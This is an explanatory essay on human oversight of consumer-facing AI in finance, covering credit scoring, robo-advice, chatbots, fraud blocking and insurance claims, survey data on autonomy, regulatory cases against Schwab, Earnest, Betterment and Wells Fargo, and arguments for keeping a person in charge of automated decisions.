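# Human oversight of consumer-facing AI in finance: who builds and supervises it, how trust forms, and whether people catch its errors

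## What consumer-facing financial AI does and where people stand in it

Banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms have long used software to make decisions about their customers. Consumer-facing AI is the part of that software whose output reaches a retail customer as a decision, recommendation, answer or action. These systems vary widely in age and complexity, from fixed questionnaires used to choose an investment portfolio to programs that move money by themselves. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, approve, stop or reverse what these systems do. What oversight can achieve depends a good deal on how the system works and what its errors look like.

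### Five uses and how each goes wrong

Suppose Ruth applies to her bank for a car loan. The bank's software calculates her credit score using a statistical predictor, a model that estimates an outcome from patterns in past cases. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) explains that developers supply records of past customers with known outcomes (here, whether each one repaid), and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, multiplies each fact about Ruth, such as her income or her missed payments, by a weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Many firms now prefer gradient boosting, which adds up a large number of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors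 left by the earlier trees.

The lender then picks a cut-off, and even with an accurate model it will refuse some people who would have repaid. For example, if it refuses everyone with more than a 5% chance of default, it refuses a hundred applicants correctly rated at 8%, of whom 92 would have repaid. With a high enough cut-off, it accepts all hundred, including the eight who default. The lender can also grant unaffordable loans, and not all of these end in default. A borrower who keeps up her payments by falling behind on the rent counts as a success in the lender's data. Refusals are also hard to learn from, since the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. And a model that was accurate at launch can become less accurate as products and customers' behaviour change, which is known as model drift.

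Ruth next puts £15,000 with a robo-adviser, an online service that builds and manages a portfolio by algorithm. Most of this work can run on rules that people wrote in advance. A questionnaire asks about her age, her goals and her attitude to losses. A scoring rule places her in a risk band, each band has its own mix of funds, and another rule buys and sells when the holdings stray from that mix. The typical harmful error is unsuitable advice. If Ruth needs the money in two years for a deposit on a flat, and the scoring rule gives that answer too little weight, the software will put most of her savings into shares, as designed. A reviewer who compares the portfolio with the rule will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the rule itself, and it affects every customer who gives the same answers.

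The chatbot at Ruth's bank works differently. Older chatbots followed scripts, while newer ones use a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text and writes an answer piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Ruth asks whether she can take money out of a fixed-term account early. The chatbot replies that she can do so free of charge, but the terms impose a penalty of ninety days' interest. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes such plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations, as a continuing risk of these models. Mills, who led the review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of how financial firms treat customers, adds that the same model may give different answers to similar questions, which makes it hard for a firm to show that it treats customers consistently. Firms can reduce both problems by tying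 answers to reliable data, such as the current product terms. They have no such control over the general-purpose chatbots that people also consult about money, and debt advisers told Mills of clients who had come to them with incorrect information from those services.

Then Ruth pays a builder, and the bank blocks the payment and freezes her account. A statistical predictor scored the payment by comparing it with her usual pattern and with known frauds, and a rule blocked it because the score passed a threshold. *AI in Consumer Finance*, a Consumer Reports survey of the American market, lists legitimate transactions flagged as fraud among its main examples of consumer harm, along with overconfident investment advice from a chatbot. Such errors are common even in a good system because fraud is rare. If 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, a model that stops 90 of them and wrongly flags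 one genuine payment in a thousand will block about 1,000 genuine payments, or about eleven for every fraud it stops. The bank can raise the threshold to block fewer genuine payments, but then more stolen money leaves customers' accounts.

Last, Ruth's car is damaged and she claims on her insurance. Several models may work on her claim: an image model estimates the repair cost from her photographs, a predictor scores the risk of fraud, rules apply the policy limits, and a language model reads the documents and drafts the reply. An AI agent can run the whole sequence. It receives a goal, divides it into steps, chooses software tools for each step, and adjusts its approach based on the results. Ruth is harmed if the insurer refuses or underpays a valid claim, which could happen if the language model misreads an exclusion in the policy and every later step relies on that misreading. If each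 of five steps is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the five roles

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. An underwriter who has to sign off Ruth's loan is in the loop. A fraud analyst who monitors blocked payments and releases those blocked by mistake is on the loop, and by the time she acts, the builder has already gone unpaid. Because a person on the loop mostly reverses errors rather than prevents them, the arrangement suits actions that are easy to undo. Mills expects firms to divide the work roughly this way, with more automation for routine, reversible tasks and human approval where the stakes for the customer are high.

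Automated financial decisions predate AI. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation. Where a lender already assessed loan applications automatically, a better model doesn't change the human role. The role changes more when software takes over steps that staff or customers used to perform. Mills describes this change with a scale of five roles for the person, citing work by Feng and colleagues on levels of autonomy for AI agents, and illustrates the scale with savings products. For a customer who wants to move £10,000 into an account that pays more interest, the roles are as follows.

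| The person's role | What the AI does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains an account's terms when asked | Finds, compares and chooses an account, applies, and moves the money |
| Collaborator | Compares accounts and refines the comparison as she adds her wishes | Shapes the comparison, chooses, and makes the switch |
| Consultant | Draws up a switching plan and asks for her preferences | Answers the questions and decides whether to follow the plan |
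| Approver | Fills in the application and prepares the transfer | Authorises the key steps |
| Observer | Switches the money within limits set in advance and keeps a log | Sets the limits, then reads the log |

The term "consultant" may be confusing at first, because it refers to the person the system consults. In the first three roles, the money stays where it is until the customer moves it, so she is in the loop whether or not she pays attention. Suppose the system has overlooked the ninety-day penalty. As an operator, she has a fair chance of noticing it in the terms when she applies. As an approver, she sees a completed form that looks ready to sign. As an observer, she learns of the penalty from the log after she has paid it.

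The approver's position depends on which steps she must approve, and Mills describes this in two ways. In one example, the customer authorises each step of the switch, which keeps her fully in the loop. Elsewhere, the approver signs off only key steps and is at most on the loop for the rest. Whoever designs the service decides which steps are key.

The same scale applies to a firm's employees. An adviser who has AI draft a letter explaining a recommendation is an operator. Underwriters are consultants when the system recommends lending decisions and they guide it on difficult cases. Staff are observers when the software handles customers' requests from start to finish and they only review quality and complaints afterward. Mills does not predict that every use will move all the way from operator to observer, and he found that firms' first deployments mostly left people as operators or collaborators.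 Some customers have already gone further. The American investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which trade on criteria the customer sets, and Robinhood also lets an agent spend on the customer's credit card.

### How much is in use, and how much runs without approval

The most recent broad figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026. Mills cites its main finding, that 81% of firms are adopting AI at some level and 40% are at an advanced stage. The 81% comprises 41% that are only running pilots, 26% that are scaling up their use, and 14% that say AI has transformed the organisation. Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and the researchers warn that those most engaged with AI were probably more likely to reply.

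Of Ruth's five encounters, firms in the same survey most often reported AI in customer support, with 252 at the pilot stage or beyond. The count was 194 for fraud detection, 183 for credit risk and underwriting, 93 for professional financial advice, and 82 for claims management. Fraud detection was relatively often fully deployed, while the other four were still mainly in pilot or development.

Other surveys give different totals. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 75% of 118 responding firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports only 21% for finance and real estate, based on a survey from early 2025. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap, since larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones and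 the government's category includes estate agents as well as banks.

There is less evidence on how many uses run without human approval. The Bank of England reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all uses. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

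The 2% figure is a weak guide to what happens to customers because it counts uses rather than decisions. If a bank has fifty AI systems and only one is fully autonomous, its figure is 2%, but if that system blocks card payments, it may make most of the decisions customers experience. The figure also covers everything firms do with AI. The largest single area was operations and IT, with 22% of uses, compared with 11% for retail banking and 10% for general insurance. Firms rated 62% of their uses as of low importance. The systems they rated as highly important were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance, where customers are likely to meet them.

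The survey data are also old. The Bank and the FCA ran their survey in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and Mills, writing in July 2026, still relies on the November 2024 edition. He writes that AI agents were "effectively absent" from surveys two years earlier. By the start of 2026, 52% of the firms in the Cambridge sample were piloting or using them, though Mills adds that most of this use remains limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

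The products on sale give some idea of the direction. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 143 AI vendors for the highest level of autonomy that their products allow. For 21% of vendors, the system only recommends and a person decides, and for 29% it acts once a person approves. Both arrangements put a human in the loop as defined above. A further 26% offer systems that act while a person can intervene, and 24% offer full autonomy. Among vendors that specialise in finance, 60% offered one of the two more autonomous arrangements, compared with 44% of general-purpose vendors. The researchers suggest that specialists can build regulatory rules and risk thresholds into a narrow, repeatable task such as transaction monitoring, and that firms then trust the product to run alone. However, a bank that buys an autonomous system can still require approval at every step. Neither survey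 measures the share of decisions about consumers that take effect without anyone's approval. That share is likely to be well above 2%, given how many payments and applications pass through automated fraud and credit systems.

### Presence, trust and error correction

Debate about these systems often conflates three questions: whether a person is in or on the loop, whether customers trust the service, and whether anybody finds and corrects the errors that harm customers. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. An underwriter who signs four hundred loans a day is present but may correct nothing. Ruth may trust the chatbot because it is quick and polite, and trust it just as much when it is wrong about the penalty. A lender that decides loans automatically has nobody in the loop at the moment of decision, but it can still find and correct errors by re-examining a sample of refusals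 every month. Mills makes the related point that if firms say a person remains in the loop, they will also need to say what that person is expected to do, what information the person sees and when the person can intervene.

The questions also require different evidence. A firm's procedures show whether a person has to approve a decision. Surveys and customers' behaviour show trust. Error correction is harder to measure because the researcher needs to know which outputs were wrong and then calculate two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies and corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 loan decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2% corrects 20 of the wrong decisions but wrongly changes 19 of the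 950 correct ones, so the bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions instead of 50.

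## Who designs, programs and supervises these systems

Before Ruth's bank scored her car loan, its staff and suppliers had made many of the choices that would decide the outcome. They had chosen what the model predicts, which data it learns from, how much risk the bank accepts, and who checks the system before and after launch. Because these people divide the work, each sees only part of the system, and harm can arise when one of them needs information that only another has.

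### The people behind one credit model

The chain starts with a product owner, the manager who runs the car loan business and decides what the model should predict. The bank wants to avoid defaults, but it has to define a default, for example as three missed payments within eighteen months. Under that definition, a borrower who misses two payments and then catches up counts as a success, and so does one who stops paying in month nineteen. The product owner could instead have the model predict whether the borrower can afford the loan. That is closer to what matters to Ruth, but the bank has far fewer records for training such a model.

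A data scientist builds the model and chooses which past customers it learns from, which facts about them to include, and how to handle missing answers. The bank has repayment records only for people it agreed to lend to, so the new system can reproduce the judgments of the staff who approved those loans. Although the data scientist knows the model better than anyone else at the bank, she knows the customers only through their data.

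A financial firm may leave some or all of this work to other companies. Consumer Reports describes an AI supply chain in which a firm creates or buys an initial model, trains it on data from its own field, and packages it for users. Separate companies can specialise in core models, computing infrastructure, data collection and cleaning, training, or packaging. A bank that buys a finished credit score receives a number and some documentation, and its contract determines how much more it may inspect.

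A validator who had no part in building the model then tests it. He might run it on the records of past customers that the data scientist held back from training, and compare predicted with actual defaults, first overall and then among younger or low-income borrowers. A compliance officer checks that the lending rules, and what the bank tells customers about them, comply with the law, usually by reading documents rather than code.

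After launch, monitoring staff must watch for model drift, and the definition of default limits how soon they can detect it. If default means three missed payments within eighteen months, the bank must wait eighteen months for complete results on its first loans. Until then, the staff depend on early signs, such as first missed payments or a change in the kind of people who apply. A senior manager is accountable for the whole system and, in some countries, personally liable under the law. When the bank refuses a loan, a front-line adviser who may have had no say in the system explains the decision to the customer.

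Titles vary between firms, and one person at a small lender may hold several of these roles, but the limits on what someone in each role can see are fairly typical.

| Role | What this person can see | What this person often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Sales, losses and targets for the loan | How the model arrives at a score |
| Data scientist | The data, the model and its test results | Customers' circumstances beyond the data |
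| Outside vendor | The inner workings of the model it sold | The bank's cut-off, its refusals and its complaints |
| Independent validator | Documentation and performance on past cases | A vendor's inner workings, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Compliance officer | Policies, contracts and statements to customers | Changes to the code that nobody reports |
| Senior manager | Summaries and totals | Faults that staff below judged to be minor |
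| Front-line adviser | The customer and the model's output | The reasons for the output, and the pattern across customers |

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the car loan, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. Each default costs the bank £5,000, and each good loan earns it £500. The product owner and her colleagues in credit risk compare two cut-offs for the same model.

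| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 70 | 50 |
| Defaulters accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 | 30 |
| Losses on defaults | £150,000 | £250,000 |
| Profit forgone on good borrowers | £40,000 | £15,000 |
| Total cost to the bank | £190,000 | £265,000 |

The bank prefers the strict cut-off, which saves it £75,000 but refuses 50 more people who would have repaid. A borrower with default probability p costs the bank £5,000p on average and earns it £500(1 − p), so a loan loses money on average when p is above 500/5,500, or about 9%. The strict cut-off refuses 70 people whom the loose one would accept, and 20 of them would default. That is a rate of 29%, well above 9%, so the bank gains by refusing them as a group.

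This calculation leaves out the effects on applicants. If the bank also counted the harm to each good borrower it refuses, such as a more expensive loan elsewhere or a job lost because they couldn't buy a car, the two cut-offs would come out equal at £1,500 a person, because 50 × £1,500 is £75,000. However, defaulting harms borrowers too, and the strict cut-off prevents 20 defaults. If each default would cost the borrower £3,000, the break-even harm per refused borrower rises to £2,700. The validator cannot settle which figures to use by testing the model, because its predictions are the same whichever figures are used.

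Someone must also decide what happens to a customer with a bad score. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, an automated system picked out accounts with suspected fraudulent deposits for employees to review. *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022) is a settlement order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and banking in the United States. It describes how, from at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts as well. The bank could have held only the suspect deposit, and it later began doing so where that was enough. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average, and the bank agreed to provide more than $160 million to over a million of them. Although employees reviewed the flagged accounts, much of the harm came from the practice they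 followed of freezing whole accounts.

### Choices that harmed customers

Regulators' orders and company filings describe other cases in which customers lost out because of decisions or mistakes by the people behind a system. These cases are a skewed sample, because faults that validators catch before launch rarely become public. They also ended in settlements, in which the broker Charles Schwab, the robo-adviser Betterment and Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the regulators' findings, and the student lender Earnest denied the allegations.

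Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as free of advisory and hidden fees, but it profited from the part of clients' money that it kept in cash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, reported in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that Schwab moved this cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on those loans and the interest it paid to clients. If a client had $10,000 in cash earning 0.1% and the bank lent it at 3%, Schwab would keep $290 a year.

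From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash in their portfolios. Its own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same level of risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the real basis was "how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab already had evidence of the problem, but the matter was settled only after the SEC investigated with help from its examiners.

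Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. The total is a poor measure of what clients lost, because about $52 million was the return of improper gains with interest and $135 million was a penalty. The trade publication InvestmentNews reported that clients who brought a class action estimated the missed gains at as much as $500 million. A judge ruled that her court could not hear the claim under federal securities law, so the estimate was not tested there. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the firm acknowledges that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", whereas the SEC said "most" conditions.

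The student loan lender Earnest made questionable choices about which facts to count when scoring applicants. It agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the settlement text, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, the company's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, in which people picked the variables and weights they expected to predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults for a particular college, so an applicant could lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

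Earnest launched the product in 2015 and used the variable until September 2017. Until June 2023, it also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the American permit for permanent residence, without first assessing whether they could repay.

The Attorney General's complaint against Earnest also covers its underwriters. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to the model, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override it on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, no written guidance on how to balance them, and no set way to record their reasons. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get better terms than the score implied, and some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student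 loans, at least partly to replicate these earlier decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' inconsistent judgments into the new model's design.

Earnest had written policies that should have caught this but mostly did not follow them. The compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but never did. The company did not test its models for disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on one protected group, such as a racial minority. Staff who refused an applicant had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted the education variables, so they chose other reasons. When software failed to generate a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it reached that decision.

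The Attorney General's office made these allegations after its own investigation. The settlement includes no count of the people affected or estimate of their losses. The $2.5 million goes to the state, which may pass some of it to consumers. Earnest also agreed to create an algorithmic oversight team, to test its lending models for fairness every year, and to let any employee report concerns about bias without repercussions.

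### Mistakes that lasted for years

Betterment's case concerns tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells a fund that has fallen below the price the client paid and buys a similar one. The client's investments barely change, but the client can set the loss against taxable gains. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), over 25,000 client accounts missed a total of about $4 million in potential tax benefits, for several separate reasons.

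Some of this followed from deliberate changes that Betterment did not tell clients about. In January 2016 it began scanning each account every other trading day instead of daily, because of limits on its total trading volume. It did not analyze at the time how this would affect clients, and it kept advertising daily scans until April 2019. About 25,000 clients lost about $1.9 million in potential benefits. Betterment also restricted harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with one from an outside manager. The restriction was reasonable because American tax rules disallow the loss if the investor buys substantially the same security within thirty days, and the two portfolios could trade the same funds. But Betterment did not disclose it from September 2017 to January 2019, and at least 3,200 accounts missed out on about $1 million.

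The rest came from two programming errors that turned off harvesting for clients who had chosen it. In one, from April 2016, two databases failed to connect properly for at least 150 accounts. Betterment learned of the fault in January 2019, when an outside investment adviser asked about it. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015 until June 2018, when a client's inquiry revealed it. Betterment fixed that error but did not tell the other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything.

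Betterment paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for affected clients. It expected the median payout to be below $100, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting*. But losses were uneven. The change in scanning cost each affected client about $76 on average, while the programming errors cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million, or nearly $1,600 each.

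According to the SEC order, Betterment adopted a policy in July 2017 that made the chief compliance officer or a delegate responsible for judging whether software changes called for new disclosures. However, until April 2021 it had no adequate procedures to ensure that the engineers who changed the algorithms talked to the compliance staff who reviewed the disclosures. Despite the policy, the false statements about daily scanning continued for almost two years. An earlier SEC order described a similar mismatch between disclosures and software at the robo-adviser Wealthfront. The company had promised to monitor all its clients' accounts for trades that would cancel the tax benefit, but from October 2012 to May 2016 nobody had programmed the software to do so.

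Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide whether struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that can let them keep their homes. A mistake in the tool's formula overstated foreclosure attorneys' fees. Borrowers never paid the inflated fees, but the error made some of them appear not to qualify, and some lost their homes. The errors affected borrowers in foreclosure between March 2010 and April 2018, according to Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors.

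The bank attributed the discovery to an internal review. In August 2018, it first reported that about 625 customers had been wrongly denied a modification, with 400 foreclosures, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018). By November, an expanded review had raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. The CFPB's 2022 order covers some 3,200 mortgage accounts and about $77.2 million in compensation, or around $24,000 an account. The 3,200 figure includes all accounts with an incorrect outcome from the process, so it is not a count of lost homes.

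The CFPB announced that Wells Fargo had known of the problem for years before addressing it. The order gives a more precise account, in which staff noticed the error in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it had not affected borrowers' chances of a modification. They tried to correct the calculation anyway, but in March 2018 the bank found that the correction had not worked. As with Betterment's joint trust accounts, people noticed the fault but misjudged its consequences. A senior manager who read a summary of the 2013 review would have seen the same mistaken conclusion.

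### Models from outside finance and code written by AI

People wrote the rules or chose the inputs in these cases, which supports the claim that humans remain central to automated finance. But the conduct mostly predates banks' use of large language models. The claim is weaker for newer systems because bank staff, who still choose what a system is for and what it may do, know less about how it works and have less control over when it changes.

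The chatbot that misinformed Ruth about her fixed-term account illustrates the difference. Her bank's staff chose the model, wrote its instructions, connected it to the product terms, and decided which questions should go to a person. That last decision partly serves as a cut-off. Staff at the model's developer, who may not have considered fixed-term accounts, chose the text it learned from and shaped how it answers. The bank's validator can ask the chatbot a thousand questions and count the wrong answers, but he cannot trace the missing penalty to a faulty line of code, as an engineer eventually could with Betterment's databases.

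His results may also date quickly, because a test covers only the version in use at the time. Consumer Reports notes that developers update the main general-purpose tools every few months, and Mills counted more than 20 releases of leading models between late 2025, when he began his review, and July 2026. Consumer Reports also points out that some products route a question among several models, which adds more parties to the supply chain. Betterment struggled to keep its own engineers and compliance staff in touch, and when the engineers work for another company, a bank depends on its contract to learn of a change at all. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace for this reason, and he warns that firms relying on similar models could fail in similar ways. A fault in a widely used model could affect customers of many banks at once, whereas Wells Fargo's faulty formula harmed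 only its own borrowers.

Consumer Reports is also concerned about incentives, because large cloud companies earn money from computing use whether or not customers benefit, and banks' internal targets often reward AI adoption or lower costs rather than better outcomes for consumers. This argument is about motives and does not measure harm. Schwab's cash allocation shows that a firm can put revenue ahead of its clients without any help from a vendor. Dependence on outside developers is a more distinctive problem, and it is greatest where no bank is involved. According to Mills, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation don't apply. No adviser, compliance officer or senior manager at a regulated firm is accountable for that advice.

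The programmer's role is also changing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own and describes an AI developer rather than a bank.

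## The arguments for keeping a person in charge

People decided what the systems in these cases would predict, which rules they would follow and who would check them. The claim that a person should also approve or review each decision about a customer needs a separate argument, and its supporters usually give several at once. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue that oversight upholds human rights, maintains accountability and fosters trust, with bank loan approval as one of their examples. They don't test whether oversight has these benefits, and a firm could achieve one without the others.

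The case for keeping a person in charge is easier to judge as four separate arguments. The arguments from error correction and confidence are empirical, since they could be refuted by evidence about how having a person in charge affects mistakes or customers' willingness to use a service. The arguments from accountability and respect are moral, and could hold even if human review never made a decision more accurate.

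### Catching the model's errors

The error-correction argument runs as follows.

1. Models make errors that harm customers.
2. People who review a model's outputs notice many of these errors and correct them.
3. Reviewers add fewer errors than they remove.
4. Therefore, review reduces harm.

The weakest premise in the argument for human oversight is that reviewers will notice when a model errs. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise the discretion of human decision-makers, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can do this work, and Green concludes from the research that they mostly cannot. Later sections examine that research for lending. Part of his explanation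 is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green writes about governments, but an underwriter who checks a credit model is in much the same position.

The reviewer's own judgment may also be biased or inconsistent. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The Massachusetts Attorney General accused Earnest's underwriters of inconsistency. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, warn in an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP that oversight without guiding principles may merely replace machine bias with human bias.

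The best reply is that a reviewer can find information the model lacks, and so need not predict better than the model from the same data. Suppose Ruth missed three card payments while she was in hospital. The model's data include the missed payments but not the reason, which an underwriter can learn by phoning her. This is soft information, which is hard to put into a data field. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He answers that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That works for a missing income figure, but less well for the many possible reasons behind a missed payment. He also warns that people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it emphasises, so the underwriter may hear about the hospital and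 still think mainly of the missed payments.

The fact that human reviewers can be biased does not show that a bank should remove them, because the model may have learned from biased staff's decisions and will then repeat their bias for every applicant with the same data. The bank needs to compare the model alone with the model plus a reviewer. The argument for keeping a person in charge therefore holds only for reviewers who have relevant information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. An underwriter who sees only the model's inputs and signs four hundred loans a day lacks both the information and the time.

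The argument gets weaker as models improve. Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. She reduces the number of errors only if ce > f(1 − e), or equivalently e > f/(c + f). The reviewer in the earlier example catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions, so her threshold is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. She therefore barely helped when the model was wrong 5% of the time. If a new model is wrong only 1% of the time, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. She corrects 4 of them but wrongly changes about 20 correct decisions, which leaves the bank with about 26 errors instead of 10.

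This calculation assumes that her two rates stay the same and that all errors do equal harm. A reviewer who catches the few disastrous errors could be worth keeping even when the model's error rate is well below the threshold. A bank may also give a more capable model harder work, such as pension advice, where its error rate is high again.

### When review protects a bad system

Green argues that human review that corrects nothing does harm, because it gives people what he calls a false sense of security about systems they would otherwise question. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of arrest, at sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion to address them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same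 one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

A lender can contradict itself in the same way if it promotes its model as more accurate and consistent than any underwriter, then answers complaints about the model by saying that an underwriter reviews every refusal. Checking Schwab clients' portfolios against the firm's own rules on cash would not have helped them, even if the reviewer had made no mistakes.

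Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He would let well-tested algorithms work largely by themselves on decisions that need little discretion, and keep people mainly or wholly in charge where discretion matters most. For example, a well-tested model might decide ordinary car loans, while a person would decide how to treat a borrower who has just lost her job. Banks do not answer to voters, so his approval stage has no obvious counterpart in consumer finance, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

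### Customers' confidence

The confidence argument is also empirical, but it concerns customers' behaviour rather than the quality of decisions.

1. Many customers will not use a financial service unless they believe that a person stands behind it.
2. Customers cannot benefit from a service that they do not use.
3. Putting a person in charge gives them that belief.
4. Therefore, firms should put a person in charge.

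The claim about what customers will refuse to use is the most doubtful. About a quarter of UK adults already trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, according to Mills, and some American investors let their own AI agents trade for them. A defender of the claim can reply that asking a chatbot about savings accounts is different from letting it manage a pension, and that customers care most about reaching a person when something has gone wrong. Green cites studies in which people judged algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones.

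Even if customers insist on a person, their insistence gives a firm little reason to make that person effective, because a reviewer who corrected nothing would reassure them just as well as long as they did not know. As AI becomes more capable, customers could come to see a person as unnecessary after a long record of reliable service, or as essential after one widely reported failure. A fluent and patient chatbot may also provide some of the reassurance that customers once got only from staff.

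### A model that is always right and a reviewer who always agrees

Two thought experiments help separate the empirical arguments from the moral ones. In the first, a lender's model is always right, so it accepts everyone who would repay and refuses everyone else. The lender refuses Ruth without giving reasons and has no staff to hear appeals.

The error-correction argument gives this lender no reason to hire a reviewer, because every reversal of the model's prediction would be a mistake. If customers use the service without one, the confidence argument gives it no reason either. Some people will conclude that Ruth has nothing to complain about, since the lender has spared her a default. Anyone who thinks she still has a legitimate complaint must believe that accountability or respect matters apart from accuracy. She might want to know why the lender refused her, or whether it would accept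 a smaller loan. She might also object to the lender's definition of repayment, which people chose and which accurate predictions cannot justify.

In practice, no lender could know that its model was always right unless somebody kept checking, and appeals are one way to check. Betterment discovered the fault in its joint trust accounts only because a client inquired. The thought experiment deliberately leaves out this benefit.

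At a hypothetical bank, Omar reviews every refusal and has full authority to reverse the model. In ten years he has never disagreed with it. His catch rate is zero, or undefined if the model made no errors, and his false override rate is zero. The bank's decisions are the same as they would have been without him, though customers may feel more confident because he is there.

Whether Omar gives them anything more depends on whether he would catch an error. He may agree with the model because he has read each file carefully and found that it is right, or he may approve the whole queue without reading it. When the model is good, very frequent agreement is only weak evidence that the decision is really automated, though Green notes that some official guidance treats it as a sign of this. If the model errs once in a thousand decisions, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99.9% of the time, almost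 as often as one who never reads the files. The bank could tell them apart by adding files with known errors to the queue.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If Ruth suffers harm, she can reasonably expect more than a correct prediction next time. The accountability argument starts from there.

1. When a decision harms a customer, someone must answer for it by explaining it, putting it right and accepting the consequences.
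2. Software cannot do this.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if that person approved it.
4. Therefore, a person must approve each decision.

The third premise is the weakest. Wells Fargo and Schwab paid for harm to customers even though no single employee had approved every decision that caused it. A company can compensate people, and a senior manager can answer for a system without seeing each output. Holding the person who approves an output responsible for it can also put the blame on the wrong person.

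*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with only limited control over a technology absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish accepts that people rather than machines should be accountable, but objects that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, and seldom one by the designers or managers.

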